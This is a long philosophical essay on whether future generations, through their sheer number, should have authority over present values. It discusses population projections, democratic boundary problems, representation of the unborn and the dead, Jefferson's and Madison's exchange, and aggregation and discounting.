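# Whether the Greater Number of Future Beings Gives Their Values More Authority Than Ours

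## What would it mean for future beings' values to have more authority than ours?

Philosophical work on future generations has mostly concerned what the living owe to people who do not exist yet, such as a stable climate or working institutions. It has less often considered what those people will value. Their views about what is good, right or worth keeping may differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of a Roman landowner who saw nothing wrong with slavery. If civilisation lasts, future people will outnumber everyone now alive. Does their number give their values more authority than ours in judging how well the future goes?

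"Future beings" here means people who do not yet exist but will or may, along with any digital minds (minds that would run on computer hardware and could be copied) that matter morally for their own sake, as people do. "Authority" means the standing of a set of values to settle a judgement. This is different from power. Future beings have no power over us, since, as Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, they cannot speak up for themselves in present politics or markets.

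The question gets much of its force from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the main moral priorities of our time. Longtermists usually argue that people in the distant future matter morally, that there may be a vast number of them, and that present actions can predictably affect how their lives go. An argument for the authority of later values uses the first two claims to support a different conclusion.

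### How many future beings there may be

UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Estimates of the total number of people in later generations are much rougher. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) multiply how long humanity might last by the number of lives per century. Mammalian species tend to last between half a million and six million years, so for their most cautious estimate they assume humanity lasts one million years, or 10,000 centuries. They also assume ten billion lives a century, close to what the UN expected for 2100, with no settlement of space and no digital minds. The product is 10¹⁴, a hundred trillion people, or about 12,000 for each person now alive. Schmidt and Barrett round this to 10,000 and advise readers to take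 such estimates with "a heavy grain of salt".

The inputs come from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021), a technical report that Newberry describes as a working draft likely to contain errors. Newberry's case for the million years starts with the survival of *Homo sapiens* for more than 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural causes carried a yearly extinction risk much above 1 in 87,000. The rate of mass extinctions, one every 30 to 100 million years, suggests an even longer future.

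A hundred trillion is the expected number of future people, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Greaves and MacAskill note that someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that no future people will exist need only halve the estimate, while someone who gives a 1% chance to a trillion people a century for 100 million years must multiply it by a hundred. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same hundred trillion from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which Earth stays habitable. An estimate of 10,000 future people for each of us is therefore compatible with a large chance that hardly any of them will ever live.

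Space settlement and digital minds push the numbers much higher. Greaves and MacAskill take these six scenarios from Newberry:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
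| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The figures from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ are the numbers of beings that particular futures would contain if they came about, not forecasts. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number is 10²⁴, which they regard as a minimum, because even a 0.01% credence in a fully settled Milky Way contributes 10³². The expected number therefore depends almost entirely on the largest scenario a person takes at all seriously. Greaves and MacAskill accept that some readers will distrust a conclusion that rests on tiny credences in speculative futures, and they rerun their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

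The rows for digital minds give the roughest estimates. For Earth, Newberry supposes that one per cent of incoming sunlight could power digital minds and divides that by the power a human brain uses, which he puts at 20 watts in the text and 12 in a footnote. His text and table also differ by a factor of ten on the size of a settled Milky Way. Neither discrepancy matters much at this level of precision.

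A more serious doubt is whether population will hold steady or grow to fill the room available. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) calculates that if birth rates everywhere settled below the level that replaces each generation, which is a little over two children per woman, only about 26 billion more people would ever be born, compared with some 120 billion so far. This is a conditional scenario, not a prediction. If birth rates began returning to replacement level in 2125, the population would level off at about eight billion, or at between two and four billion if the return began fifty years later. But *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) concludes that persistent low fertility is "a likely future".

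Extinction risk also reduces the expected number of future people. Newberry cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 17% for the risk of an existential catastrophe within the next century. If that risk recurred every century and every catastrophe meant extinction, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 50 billion future people, or about six for each person alive today. Newberry answers that humanity may reduce the risk and keep it low, but Schmidt and Barrett call this assumption controversial.

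Barring an early catastrophe, future people will outnumber us by three or six to one even on the pessimistic calculations. We can be much more confident that they will be the majority than we can be about its size. If the rule is that any majority wins, a ratio of three to one gives their values as much authority as 10,000 to one. But the difference could be decisive if the rule weighs numbers against something else, such as how well informed each judgement is.

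### Interests and values

These estimates cover only the number of future lives, not what the people living them will care about. Newberry explicitly assumes that a "human-life-equivalent" will remain a meaningful unit, and he says in a note that natural selection or some other process may transform our descendants. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. The future majority may include minds very unlike ours.

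Suppose a factory today leaks a slow poison into a river, and people living downstream in two hundred years will fall ill from it. The leak damages their interests, meaning whatever makes their own lives go better or worse. Suppose also that these people care about rivers only as a water supply and would be willing to run this one through a pipe. That attitude is one of their values, meaning what they hold to be good or right, including for lives other than their own. Their illness gives us a reason to stop the leak whatever they think of rivers. It is a separate question whether their indifference gives us any reason to value the river less.

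Longtermists' arguments mostly concern the illness. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, an earlier version of their paper, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) observe that most of us now think one person's welfare matters as much as another's, whatever their race, gender, class or location, and suggest that the same holds whenever the person lives. For the purposes of calculation, Greaves and MacAskill measure the value of a future by its total welfare. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a pipe is a poor replacement for a river.

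Interests and values are not always distinct. On some theories of well-being, a person's life goes better when the world matches her preferences, so a piped river may serve the interests of people who want one. Proponents of these theories disagree about whether preferences about things outside one's own life count, and many of the values at issue here concern such things.

### What authority could rest on

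Suppose that nearly everyone alive in 2300 will favour piping the river. One reason to give their view weight is that they have a claim to be counted. In a vote, each person's opinion counts because it is hers, whether or not it is wise. Schmidt and Barrett describe democracy, roughly, as equal say or representation for all constituents, and the hard part is deciding who the constituents are. If future people are among them, each additional person who favours piping the river adds to the count for that view.

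A view may also carry weight as evidence of what is right. The people of 2300 will know how two more centuries went, and if they all reach the same verdict, they may have noticed something we missed. Their numbers strengthen this evidence only under certain conditions. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a result in probability theory, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member if, among other conditions, the members are competent enough and judge independently. If a thousand people only repeat what one teacher told them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

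Or the people of 2300 may simply have a right to decide, because it will be their river. Political philosophers discuss such a right in terms of legitimacy. Schmidt and Barrett explain that a legitimate government is, at a minimum, permitted to use its power, and on more demanding accounts its subjects must also obey it. The number of people matters little here. A village has as much right to run its own affairs as a city, and a generation of two billion would have as much right to run its own century as one of ten billion.

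Someone can easily have one kind of authority without the others. A visiting hydrologist may be the best judge of the river but have no vote in the town, and the town council may have the right to make a plainly bad decision.

A right to decide the future is a right to control it, which is different from judging it. Someone can think a piped river is a loss without stopping anybody from piping it. Greaves and MacAskill describe an extreme case of control, in which an authoritarian leader uses a superintelligent AI to crush ideological rivals and then hands society over to a successor system with his own goals built in. Much of what repels us in that case is the control, since a ruler who merely died convinced that his great-grandchildren would go astray would have wronged nobody. Schmidt and Barrett warn against locking in our values because they may be mistaken. That is a reason to limit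 what we impose on later people, but we can still have opinions about what they do. We may also have less control over later people than it seems. Schmidt and Barrett report Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments do not rule future people at all, because future people can repeal the laws.

Later people may have an excellent claim to run their own world, but that leaves open whether their values should be the standard for judging how well it has gone.

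### The argument from numbers

The case for the authority of the majority to come has a simple shape:

1. Future beings will far outnumber the living.
2. A being's date of birth does not reduce the weight of its values.
3. Where values conflict, those with the greater weight should prevail.
4. So where future beings' values conflict with ours, theirs should prevail.

The second premise draws on the idea of impartiality between times. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit among its defenders, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. But impartiality about what happens to people does not establish impartiality about what they believe, which needs its own defence. Impartiality between times also allows discounting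 for other reasons. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, would heavily discount the well-being of people more than a few thousand years away because they are unlikely to exist.

Future beings' values can conflict with ours only if there is value drift, which is change over time in what a population values, whatever the cause. Drift also creates a problem for the conclusion, which gives weight to a set of values, whereas premise 1 concerns the number of beings. If values keep drifting, people in the year 12,000 may disagree with people in 2300 as much as either group would disagree with us. If a hundred trillion future people were split evenly among 20,000 outlooks, each outlook would have five billion adherents, fewer than the number of people alive today, who also disagree with one another. The argument is strongest where future beings share a view that we reject.

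The main replies attack different premises. Some philosophers answer the claim about numbers by noting that our choices help determine how many future beings there will be and which ones. This also gives rise to the non-identity problem (people who owe their existence to a choice can hardly complain that it made them worse off). Critics of the claim about dates of birth deny that people who do not yet exist fall under the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Others reject equal weight on the ground that we will have shaped what later people value. A related objection is that later values may have spread because their holders multiplied or persuaded more than others did, rather than because the values were better. Against the claim that the greater weight should prevail, some object that no acceptable rule for adding up preferences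 yields that result, and others that large numbers of people are often poor evidence of what is right. A last objection to this claim is that a judgement about the future is not an election, and the living may use their own values to make it.

Many philosophers take a person's own values to be idealised ones, meaning what that person would value with more knowledge, more reflection and better self-understanding, rather than their current opinions. If the Roman landowner had fully understood the lives of his slaves, he might have condemned slavery himself. Our verdict on Rome would then agree with his own better judgement rather than overrule it because there are more of us. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this approach when he proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Anyone who takes it still has to decide whether to idealise only the values of people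 alive now or also those of the future majority.

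## Do democratic principles give people who do not yet exist a say?

The argument from numbers requires that future people have a claim to be counted. They have such a claim if they belong to "the people" who decide in a democracy.

Suppose a town is about to vote on piping its river. It must first decide whether the voters include the villagers downstream, the twelve-year-olds who will live with the result longest, or people who will be born there in 2200. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic procedure cannot solve it, because the town would have to decide who may vote before it could vote on the question. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, gives the example that we cannot find out whether children should vote by asking them to vote on it. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers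 of democracy had almost totally neglected the problem, but it now has a large literature. Bengtson (2020), in *Who Should Decide?*, identifies two leading answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone who is bound by it.

### How the all-affected principle produces a future majority

Most theorists hold that a decision affects a person when it makes a difference to her interests. On this view, the principle applies across borders. Bengtson notes that if one country votes on sending aid to another, the people who would receive the aid have a claim to take part. The principle applies just as easily across time, since a factory that leaks poison today can make people ill in two hundred years.

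In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is circular as usually stated. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. If the town votes to leave the river alone, the vote may turn out not to affect anyone in 2200. People living then would have had no claim to take part, even though the vote could have gone the other way. Goodin proposed including everyone whom the decision might possibly affect, and he accepted that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

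Some present decisions, such as how much carbon to emit or whether to risk human extinction, may affect everyone who will ever live. If everyone affected by a decision has a claim to a say in it, then all those people have a claim to a say in these decisions. Democracies normally give each voter one vote, and later people will outnumber us, so they would win any vote in which they agreed with one another and disagreed with us. In *Representing the Future*, Campos (2020) cites the philosopher Robin Attfield and warns that counting present and future people equally would give the unborn a supermajority, which Campos sees as a reason not to include them on equal terms.

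How large the supermajority would be depends on how many people are still to come. Suppose that each of the 8.2 billion people now alive has one vote, and so does each later person. The population estimates of Spears and colleagues, Newberry, and Greaves and MacAskill then give these results:

| Future | Later people | Share of votes left to the living |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates below replacement everywhere | 26 billion | 24% |
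| A 17% risk of extinction every century | 50 billion | 14% |
| A million years on Earth | 100 trillion | 0.008%, or one vote in 12,000 |
| A million years on Earth, with digital minds | 10¹⁸ | one vote in 120 million |

But equal votes may be the wrong rule. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. When stakes are very unequal, they argued, equal power leaves the people most concerned at the mercy of people who hardly care. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, defends the same view with the example of friends choosing a film. If they all care about the same amount, they should have equal votes. But if romantic comedies give one of them nightmares for days, it seems fair for her vote to count more.

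If votes are weighted by how much each person has at stake, the living hold *sL* / (*sL* + *F*) of the votes, where *L* is the number of living people, *F* is the number of later people, and *s* is the average living person's stake divided by the average later person's. If there are 12,000 later people for each living person, the living keep half the votes only if they have, on average, 12,000 times as much at stake.

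The effects of most decisions fade, so the living can keep a substantial share of the votes even if many more people will live after them. Suppose that each later population is as large as ours and has half the stake of the one before. The later stakes add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds our own stake of 1, so the living keep at least half the votes however long humanity lasts. If stakes shrink by only a tenth each time, the later ones can add up to nearly nine times ours, and the living may keep only about a tenth of the votes. On this version of the principle, a very long future matters much only for decisions whose effects hardly fade, such as those that risk human extinction.

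Angell uses the weighted principle to make a more modest claim, that younger voters should have more voting power than older ones because they will live longer with the results of an election. But Angell would give the vote only to people who already have the capacity to lead an autonomous life, which excludes the unborn.

### Why being affected might earn someone a vote

So far the principle concerns people's interests. Whether it also gives their values authority depends on why affected people should have a say. Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen discuss three reasons: a vote lets people protect their interests, it lets them govern themselves, and including them maximises utility.

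Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, traces the appeal to interests from Aristotle to John Stuart Mill, who thought each person was the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests. It is sometimes called the shoe-pinching argument, because the wearer knows where the shoe pinches. On this view, a person's opinions matter because they help to protect her interests, so we can protect the water supply of people in 2300 without sharing their views about rivers.

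This reasoning also limits which decisions later people may claim a say in. Angell holds that an interest is relevant only if it bears on how a person lives her life. Someone in 2300 who merely disapproves of how people lived in 2100 has no such interest at stake, so her disapproval gives her no say, let alone the authority to judge all of history. Her disapproval would count if well-being consisted in getting the world one prefers, but then our preferences about 2300 would count too.

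Some writers, including Whelan, think that only people whom a decision harms should have a say in it. Bengtson disagrees, arguing that a rich man has an interest in getting a tax cut just as he has an interest in avoiding a tax rise. The dispute matters for future people because, if a climate policy changes who is born, it is hard to say that it harms the people born as a result, unless their lives are not worth living. A version of the all-affected principle that counts only harm would therefore leave most of them out. Bengtson notes that this would weaken the objection of critics such as Torbjörn Tännsjö, who fault the principle for including future people.

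Self-government is a more direct reason to count values. If I have to live by other people's moral views, I am not governing myself, however well they look after me. Bengtson borrows Daniel Groll's example of Bob, who needs surgery but does not want it. If Bob's doctor treats his refusal as just one consideration to weigh against the good the operation would do him, she fails to respect his authority over his own life, even if she decides not to operate.

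But Bob's authority is over his own body. Bengtson cites Daniel Viehoff's observation that when a democracy takes over decisions people used to make separately, each person gains a tiny share of control over everyone else's life and loses a large share of control over her own. An electorate for all time would do the same to whole generations. In an electorate of ten billion contemporaries, a person in 2300 would have one ten-billionth of the control over her own century. In an electorate of a hundred trillion people from all centuries, her share would be ten thousand times smaller, and she would have an equally tiny share of control over every other century. No century would govern itself. So if later people's values have authority because people should run their own lives, that authority seems to cover their own time and not ours.

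Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen reject the self-government rationale altogether. They argue that a vote may give an individual no more control over her life, and that a collective can govern itself without any particular member's vote. If they are right, the rationale cannot support the authority of later values either.

The utilitarian rationale for including people is ultimately about their interests. If the aim is to produce as much welfare as possible, people's values matter because they help us work out what would make lives go well. A good estimate of future people's welfare would do just as well as their votes, and perhaps better, since a majority may vote for something it barely cares about at the expense of something a minority badly needs.

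### Voters who cannot vote

Even if future people deserve a say, somebody else would have to exercise it for them. Campos explains that representation normally involves authorisation and accountability. Voters choose a representative and can remove her if she serves them badly, but the unborn can do neither. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, adds that living people can also publicly dispute claims made on their behalf. Nurses can correct a politician who misrepresents their views, but people who will live in 2300 cannot. Setälä also notes that people may invoke future generations for goals almost anyone would accept, such as a liveable environment, for disputed ones, such as keeping certain cultural values alive, or for immoral ones, such as restoring an empire.

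This is a much bigger problem for values than for basic interests. Thompson thinks we can be fairly confident that people in the remote future will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. We can't be nearly as confident about what they will think of wild rivers, religion or the moral status of animals. Somebody who votes on behalf of future people's values is either guessing or, more likely, substituting her own, so in practice the future majority's votes would be extra votes for some living people.

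Ben Saunders objects to counting people who cannot take part. Cruz (2018) quotes him in *The Case for Democratic Patients* as saying, "Democracy is based on respecting people as agents, rather than merely as patients." An agent can express a view, while a patient can only have things done to or for her. Saunders thinks that ruling in the interests of patients may be good, but that it is guardianship rather than democracy.

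Cruz replies by comparing democracy to a jury, which has to consider all the relevant evidence fairly. He argues that the interests of beings who cannot take part, such as young children, animals and future humans, are relevant evidence because democratic decisions affect them. A fair process would take their interests into account, though it need not always satisfy them.

That seems a good answer as far as interests go, but it does not meet Saunders's point about agency, which is that a democracy should follow what people say they want, and future people have not said anything yet. Setälä similarly describes the all-affected principle as a principle of justice, whereas democracy is about self-government. People in 2300 will have opinions, argue and vote like us, so they will not always lack agency, but they cannot exercise it now.

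### Are future people subject to our laws?

The all-subjected principle gives a say to a smaller group than the all-affected principle does. Someone who breathes smoke from a factory in a neighbouring country is affected by that country's laws but does not have to obey them, so she gets a vote only under the all-affected principle. A person can also be subject to a law that does not affect her, as someone without a car is subject to the parking rules.

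Most laws have no expiry date, which suggests that later people are subject to ours. Ludvig Beckman replies that later people can repeal them. Gosseries develops this reply by comparing these laws with laws that apply abroad. France can make it a crime for its citizens to do certain things in other countries, and it can enforce that law at home because offenders may return or may own property there. A generation cannot enforce its laws this way on people it never coexists with, because neither can travel to the other's time. Gosseries imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that requires special commemorations of the genocide in 2115 and 2215. If Armenians abolish the duty in 2114, the legislators of 2021 can do nothing about it. He argues that ruling people requires being able to enforce rules as well as make them, so we do not rule distant generations even though we leave them rules.

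Bengtson, however, concludes that the all-subjected principle would sometimes include future people, and gives a case that seems to support this. Suppose a country decides that everyone born after 1 January 2025 must serve in the army for a year at 19, because military discipline will improve their characters. The country would be paternalistically subjecting people to a rule before they exist.

The two arguments are compatible, at least in this case, because many of those who passed the conscription law will still be alive to enforce it nineteen years later. Gosseries denies only that we can rule people whose lives will never overlap with ours. At around 130 million births a year, some ten billion people will be born in the next eighty years, so the future people we could rule in his sense are at most a little more numerous than the living, far short of the hundred trillion.

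Gosseries does not think this makes the all-subjected principle a good one. Destroying an island keeps people off it more reliably than a law against landing there, but only the law subjects anyone to a rule. He adds that it would be strange if we needed democratic legitimacy to regulate the colour of future ice cream but not to risk the end of humanity. He concludes that effects of that size would call for involving future people if that were possible, but it is not. We are left with democracy among the living, and with duties of justice and morality towards those who come later.

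Bengtson rejects both principles because he thinks neither can explain why a particular affected or subjected person must have a vote. He explores the alternative that democracy matters because it is part of living together as equals. We do not have that relationship with people who will be born long after our deaths, so on this view they should have no vote, even on climate policy.

### Representing the future without counting heads

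Several theorists accept that present democracies neglect the future and have designed institutions to correct this. None of the proposals discussed here gives future people votes in proportion to their number. That would be hard to do, because if the living made up one in 12,000 voters, they would be entitled to a twentieth of a seat in a 600-seat parliament.

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed in 1983 that future generations be represented in the legislature. Andrew Dobson's 1996 version reserves some seats for representatives whom environmental groups would supply and elect. Ekeli's *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (2016) assumes for discussion that these representatives would get 5 or 10 per cent of the seats. They could propose laws and inform the debate, and their voters would presumably punish them for neglecting the future.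 But Ekeli objects that other people also care about later generations, that pensions and public debt matter to those generations too, and that a small bloc could not stop a short-sighted majority. Dobson's plan would also give environmentalists two votes each, unless they gave up their ordinary one. Thompson argues that any quota would be arbitrary and would undermine equal representation, the principle the special seats are supposed to serve.

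Ekeli would instead give new powers to ordinary legislators. If a third of them believed that a bill could seriously harm later generations, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum, to be held one to two years later. They would first have to make a plausible case for the harm, which the bill's supporters would then have to rebut. A constitutional court would settle disputes. The proposal would make it harder to rush through laws that harm future people, but it would give them no votes, and the legislators would still answer only to living voters.

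Thompson proposes trustees who would protect the ability of later citizens to govern themselves, whatever they turn out to want. He adapts John Locke's condition on taking land from the common stock, that one must leave "enough and as good" for others. In Thompson's less demanding version, the present generation must leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as it has. A commission or an assembly of ordinary citizens could act as trustees. They might be able to suspend a law until a court had reviewed it, or require governments to justify measures that limit later voters. Thompson also suggests they could call limited constitutional conventions, so that old rules do not bind new majorities.

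Thompson's plan does the most for later people's values. Because we don't know what later citizens will want, he would leave them able to decide for themselves. This fits the self-government rationale well, since it gives them control over their own affairs but not ours, however many of them there are.

In *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, which is mainly concerned with climate policy and international law, Lawrence and Reder (2025) argue that the all-affected principle is part of most, if not all, theories of democracy. They suggest that it provides a basis for including future generations in the people, and they take this to justify proxies who would speak for them. But members of a democratic people normally have equal votes, so anyone who admits the unborn as members must explain why they get spokespeople instead of a majority. The best explanation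 is probably that we know something about their interests and very little about how they would vote, but then the case for proxies does not rest on how many future people there will be.

### The dead outnumber us too

About 120 billion people have been born so far, so the dead outnumber the living by roughly fourteen to one. If we must defer to the unborn because there are so many of them, we may also have to defer to the dead.

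Bengtson argues that the all-affected principle includes the dead. If people can suffer harm after death, as most philosophers think, present decisions affect the dead. He adds that a decision can change a dead person's legal position. Steve Jobs received 141 patents posthumously, so a change in patent law would affect him. The dead could also have a say, because a person could state in her will how she wanted to vote and a trustee could cast the vote. In this respect the dead are easier to represent than the unborn, because they had the chance to tell us what they wanted.

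Bengtson does not think that the dead should vote, but he offers this as an implication that supporters of the principle should face. Angell tries to avoid the implication by raising two doubts. First, if Jobs did not care what happened to his patents after his death, a change in the law would neither help nor harm him, so he would have no stake in it. Second, it is hard to explain how an event after someone's death can harm the person they were before it without some kind of backwards causation. Both doubts are reasonable, but Angell admits that the second leaves the challenge inconclusive.

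In *Orthodoxy* (1908), G. K. Chesterton called tradition "the democracy of the dead" and said that it gives our ancestors votes. Democrats refuse to disqualify people because of the accident of their birth, and he thought the accident of their death was no better a reason. His argument closely resembles the claim that a being's date of birth does not reduce the weight of its values. Someone who accepts that claim for people born after us should apparently accept it for people born before us.

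One reply is that we can still make future people's lives better or worse, but we can no longer help the dead. That is a good reason to care more about the interests of future people, but it does not separate the two groups' values. Piping the river would go against the wishes of ancestors who wanted it to run free, just as leaving it alone would go against the wishes of descendants who would rather have the pipe. Either group could hold its view even if the river made no difference to their own lives. Another reply is that the dead knew less than we do and later people will know more. That may be true, but it is a reason to defer to people who know more, whether or not they are entitled to a say.

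Counting everyone who ever lives would not always favour the future. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the dead would be about a thousandth of the electorate. But if only 26 billion more are ever born, the dead would hold about three-quarters of the votes, and a majority of all human beings might well approve of hereditary monarchy. Most people who want to count the unborn would presumably reject that result. To do so, they would need a reason to count later people's values but not earlier people's, and the all-affected principle does not provide one.

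### Each generation in its own time

Perhaps neither the dead nor the unborn should have a vote in our affairs, and each generation should govern while it is alive. Thomas Jefferson argued for a radical form of this view in a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789. He took it to be self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but must not ruin it. He said that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another. From mortality tables he calculated that most of the adults alive at any date would be dead about nineteen years later. After that, the majority that had agreed to a law or a public debt would no longer exist. He concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years, and that no generation may run up debts it cannot pay off within that time.

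Jefferson anticipated the reply that later people can always repeal a law they dislike. He thought a power of repeal would leave them as free as an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. No actual government allows this, he argued, because representation is unequal, factions get control of assemblies, and private interests stand in the way.

Madison replied in February 1790 that frequent expiry would deprive governments of the respect that comes with age, and that each deadline would encourage factions and risk a period with no government. Property that depended on laws about to lapse would lose value. He also thought that some debts bind later people fairly. The living benefit from improvements made by the dead and may owe something in return, and a nation that borrows to fight off a conqueror does so partly for its descendants. His main answer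 was that people tacitly consent to the laws they inherit as long as they do not reject them. Without tacit consent, he argued, every law would need fresh and unanimous approval whenever a new member of society came of age.

In an argument close to Madison's, Gosseries suggests that the living implicitly re-enact the rules they leave in place. If some people want to amend an old constitution and others block them, the dispute is among the living. He concedes that inherited rules can be very hard to change, which was Jefferson's complaint. A two-thirds majority requirement set by people now dead can let a minority of the living defeat what most of them want.

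Neither Jefferson nor Madison thought that a generation could impose its values on later ones without limit. Madison's position allows us to leave our successors laws, institutions and some debts, as long as they can reject the laws and benefit from the debts. Jefferson would allow even less. On either view, people in 2300 have a right to decide about their river however many of them there are, but that right gives them no authority over what we do with it in the meantime. Under both views, we also may not make a law against piping the river nearly impossible for them to repeal.

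This division is harder to apply to choices that cannot be undone. In 2021 the German Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law violated fundamental rights, because the emissions it allowed until 2030 left too few options for the years afterwards. Gosseries notes that we can restrict later people's freedom as much by changing their circumstances as by passing laws. Later people can dig up a pipe, but they cannot bring back a species of fish that lived only in that river. Whether we save the species or let it die out, we act on our own values, but only if we save it will later people be able to decide again.

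## Does adding up everyone's preferences let later generations decide?

A vote doesn't measure how much each voter cares. Economists and utilitarian philosophers usually prefer aggregation, which means combining many individuals' preferences or interests into one overall ranking by a stated rule. The most common rule is to estimate how good each option would be for every person, or how strongly every person would prefer it, and add up the results. A sum can include the unborn because nobody has to take part in it, and if it includes a hundred trillion of them, their preferences may far outweigh ours.

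### Why later people might weigh as much as we do

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view. He thought the only reason to care less about later people was that we are less certain how our acts will affect them, or whether they will exist at all. Frank Ramsey took the same view in 1928, in a paper on how much of its income a nation should save. According to Caplin and Leahy's *The Social Discount Rate* (2000), Ramsey accepted that private individuals discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes, but thought it "ethically indefensible" for a government to do the same. They add that most economists have ignored this view or dismissed it as paternalistic.

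Kenneth Arrow described an intermediate position, in which each generation accepts an ethical obligation to treat all generations equally but does not feel compelled to sacrifice itself completely to it. Each generation in effect discounts the whole future, even though it would like all later generations to be treated alike. On this account, people who discount may agree with Sidgwick about what later lives are worth but deny that morality can require them to sacrifice everything.

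Impartiality between times does not by itself require adding. Someone could be impartial by judging each possible future by its worst-off generation, whenever that generation lives. The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person ranks risky options consistently, in the sense that expected utility theory requires, and that society's ranking is consistent in the same way. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

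*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ measures how much the first person prefers an option, *w*₁ is the weight on her preferences, and so on for everyone else.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If the social ranking must also follow any preference that nobody opposes, every weight has to be positive, but a weight of 1 for each living person and a millionth for each later one would meet that condition. The weights also do not mean much until we can compare how strongly different people prefer things, because we could multiply all of one person's utilities by ten, divide her weight by ten, and get the same ranking.

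In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi asked us to rank societies as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in them. If "anyone" includes people born in the year 12,000, each of them gets the same weight as each of us. But whether it should include them is the question we started with. Harsanyi also assumed a fixed set of people, although our choices affect how many later people there will be.

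### One disagreement under three sets of weights

Suppose that all 8 billion living people want the world's last wild rivers to flow freely, that 10¹⁴ later people would all rather have them piped, and that everyone cares equally strongly. The later people are spread over a million years, or about 40,000 generations of 25 years each. Harsanyi's theorem permits all of the following weights on these people's preferences.

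| Rule | Share of the weight held by the living | How much more strongly the living must care to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per head | 0.008% | 12,500 times |
| Equal weight per generation | 0.0025% | 40,000 times |
| Weight shrinks by a tenth each generation | 10% | 9 times |

Giving each generation equal weight would reduce the influence of people now alive, although a similar rule protects small states in the United States Senate by giving them as many seats as large ones. The 10¹⁴ later people average only 2.5 billion per generation, while the 8 billion now alive were born over most of a century and amount to about three generations. Treating them as one generation removes two-thirds of their weight. Counting them as three would only restore their share to about 0.008%.

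Giving each generation equal weight does protect a generation from larger ones. If digital minds raised the number of later people to 10¹⁸ over the same period, the living would still have one part in 40,000 of the total weight, far more than if each person had equal weight. But the rule cannot protect a generation from being outnumbered by other generations, which is why the living are still outweighed over a million years.

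The living fare better when weights shrink. They keep a tenth of the total, just as they did when stakes shrank by a tenth each generation. The first seven generations, including ours, hold just over half. If values drift slowly, those generations are the most likely to have values like ours, so the living might often be on the winning side. They would still lose if all later generations disagreed with them.

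Reducing the weight by a tenth with each generation amounts to a discount rate of about 0.4% a year. Halving it with each generation requires a rate of about 2.8% and would leave the living with half the total weight. *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky 1996) describes a rate of 5% as standard. At that rate, the living would hold about 70% and would outweigh everyone to come. A difference of a couple of percentage points in the discount rate can therefore change the answer, and adding up preferences gives us no reason to choose one rate over another.

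Using a different formula to combine preferences makes little difference. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, contrast theories that value a world by summing over individuals with theories that do not, such as average utilitarianism. When the same people exist whichever option we choose, the average is the sum divided by a fixed number, so both rank the options identically. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the badly off, might favour the living if later people are richer. But even if every later person were so well off that her preferences weighed a tenth as much as ours, the living's share of the total weight would rise only from 0.008% to 0.08%.

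### Generations without end

Economists often model humanity as an endless sequence of generations, which saves them from guessing when the last one will live. With *N* generations, we can give each a weight of 1/*N*, but that weight shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, and in an endless sequence no generation would count. Economists usually solve this by discounting, which means giving later generations less weight.

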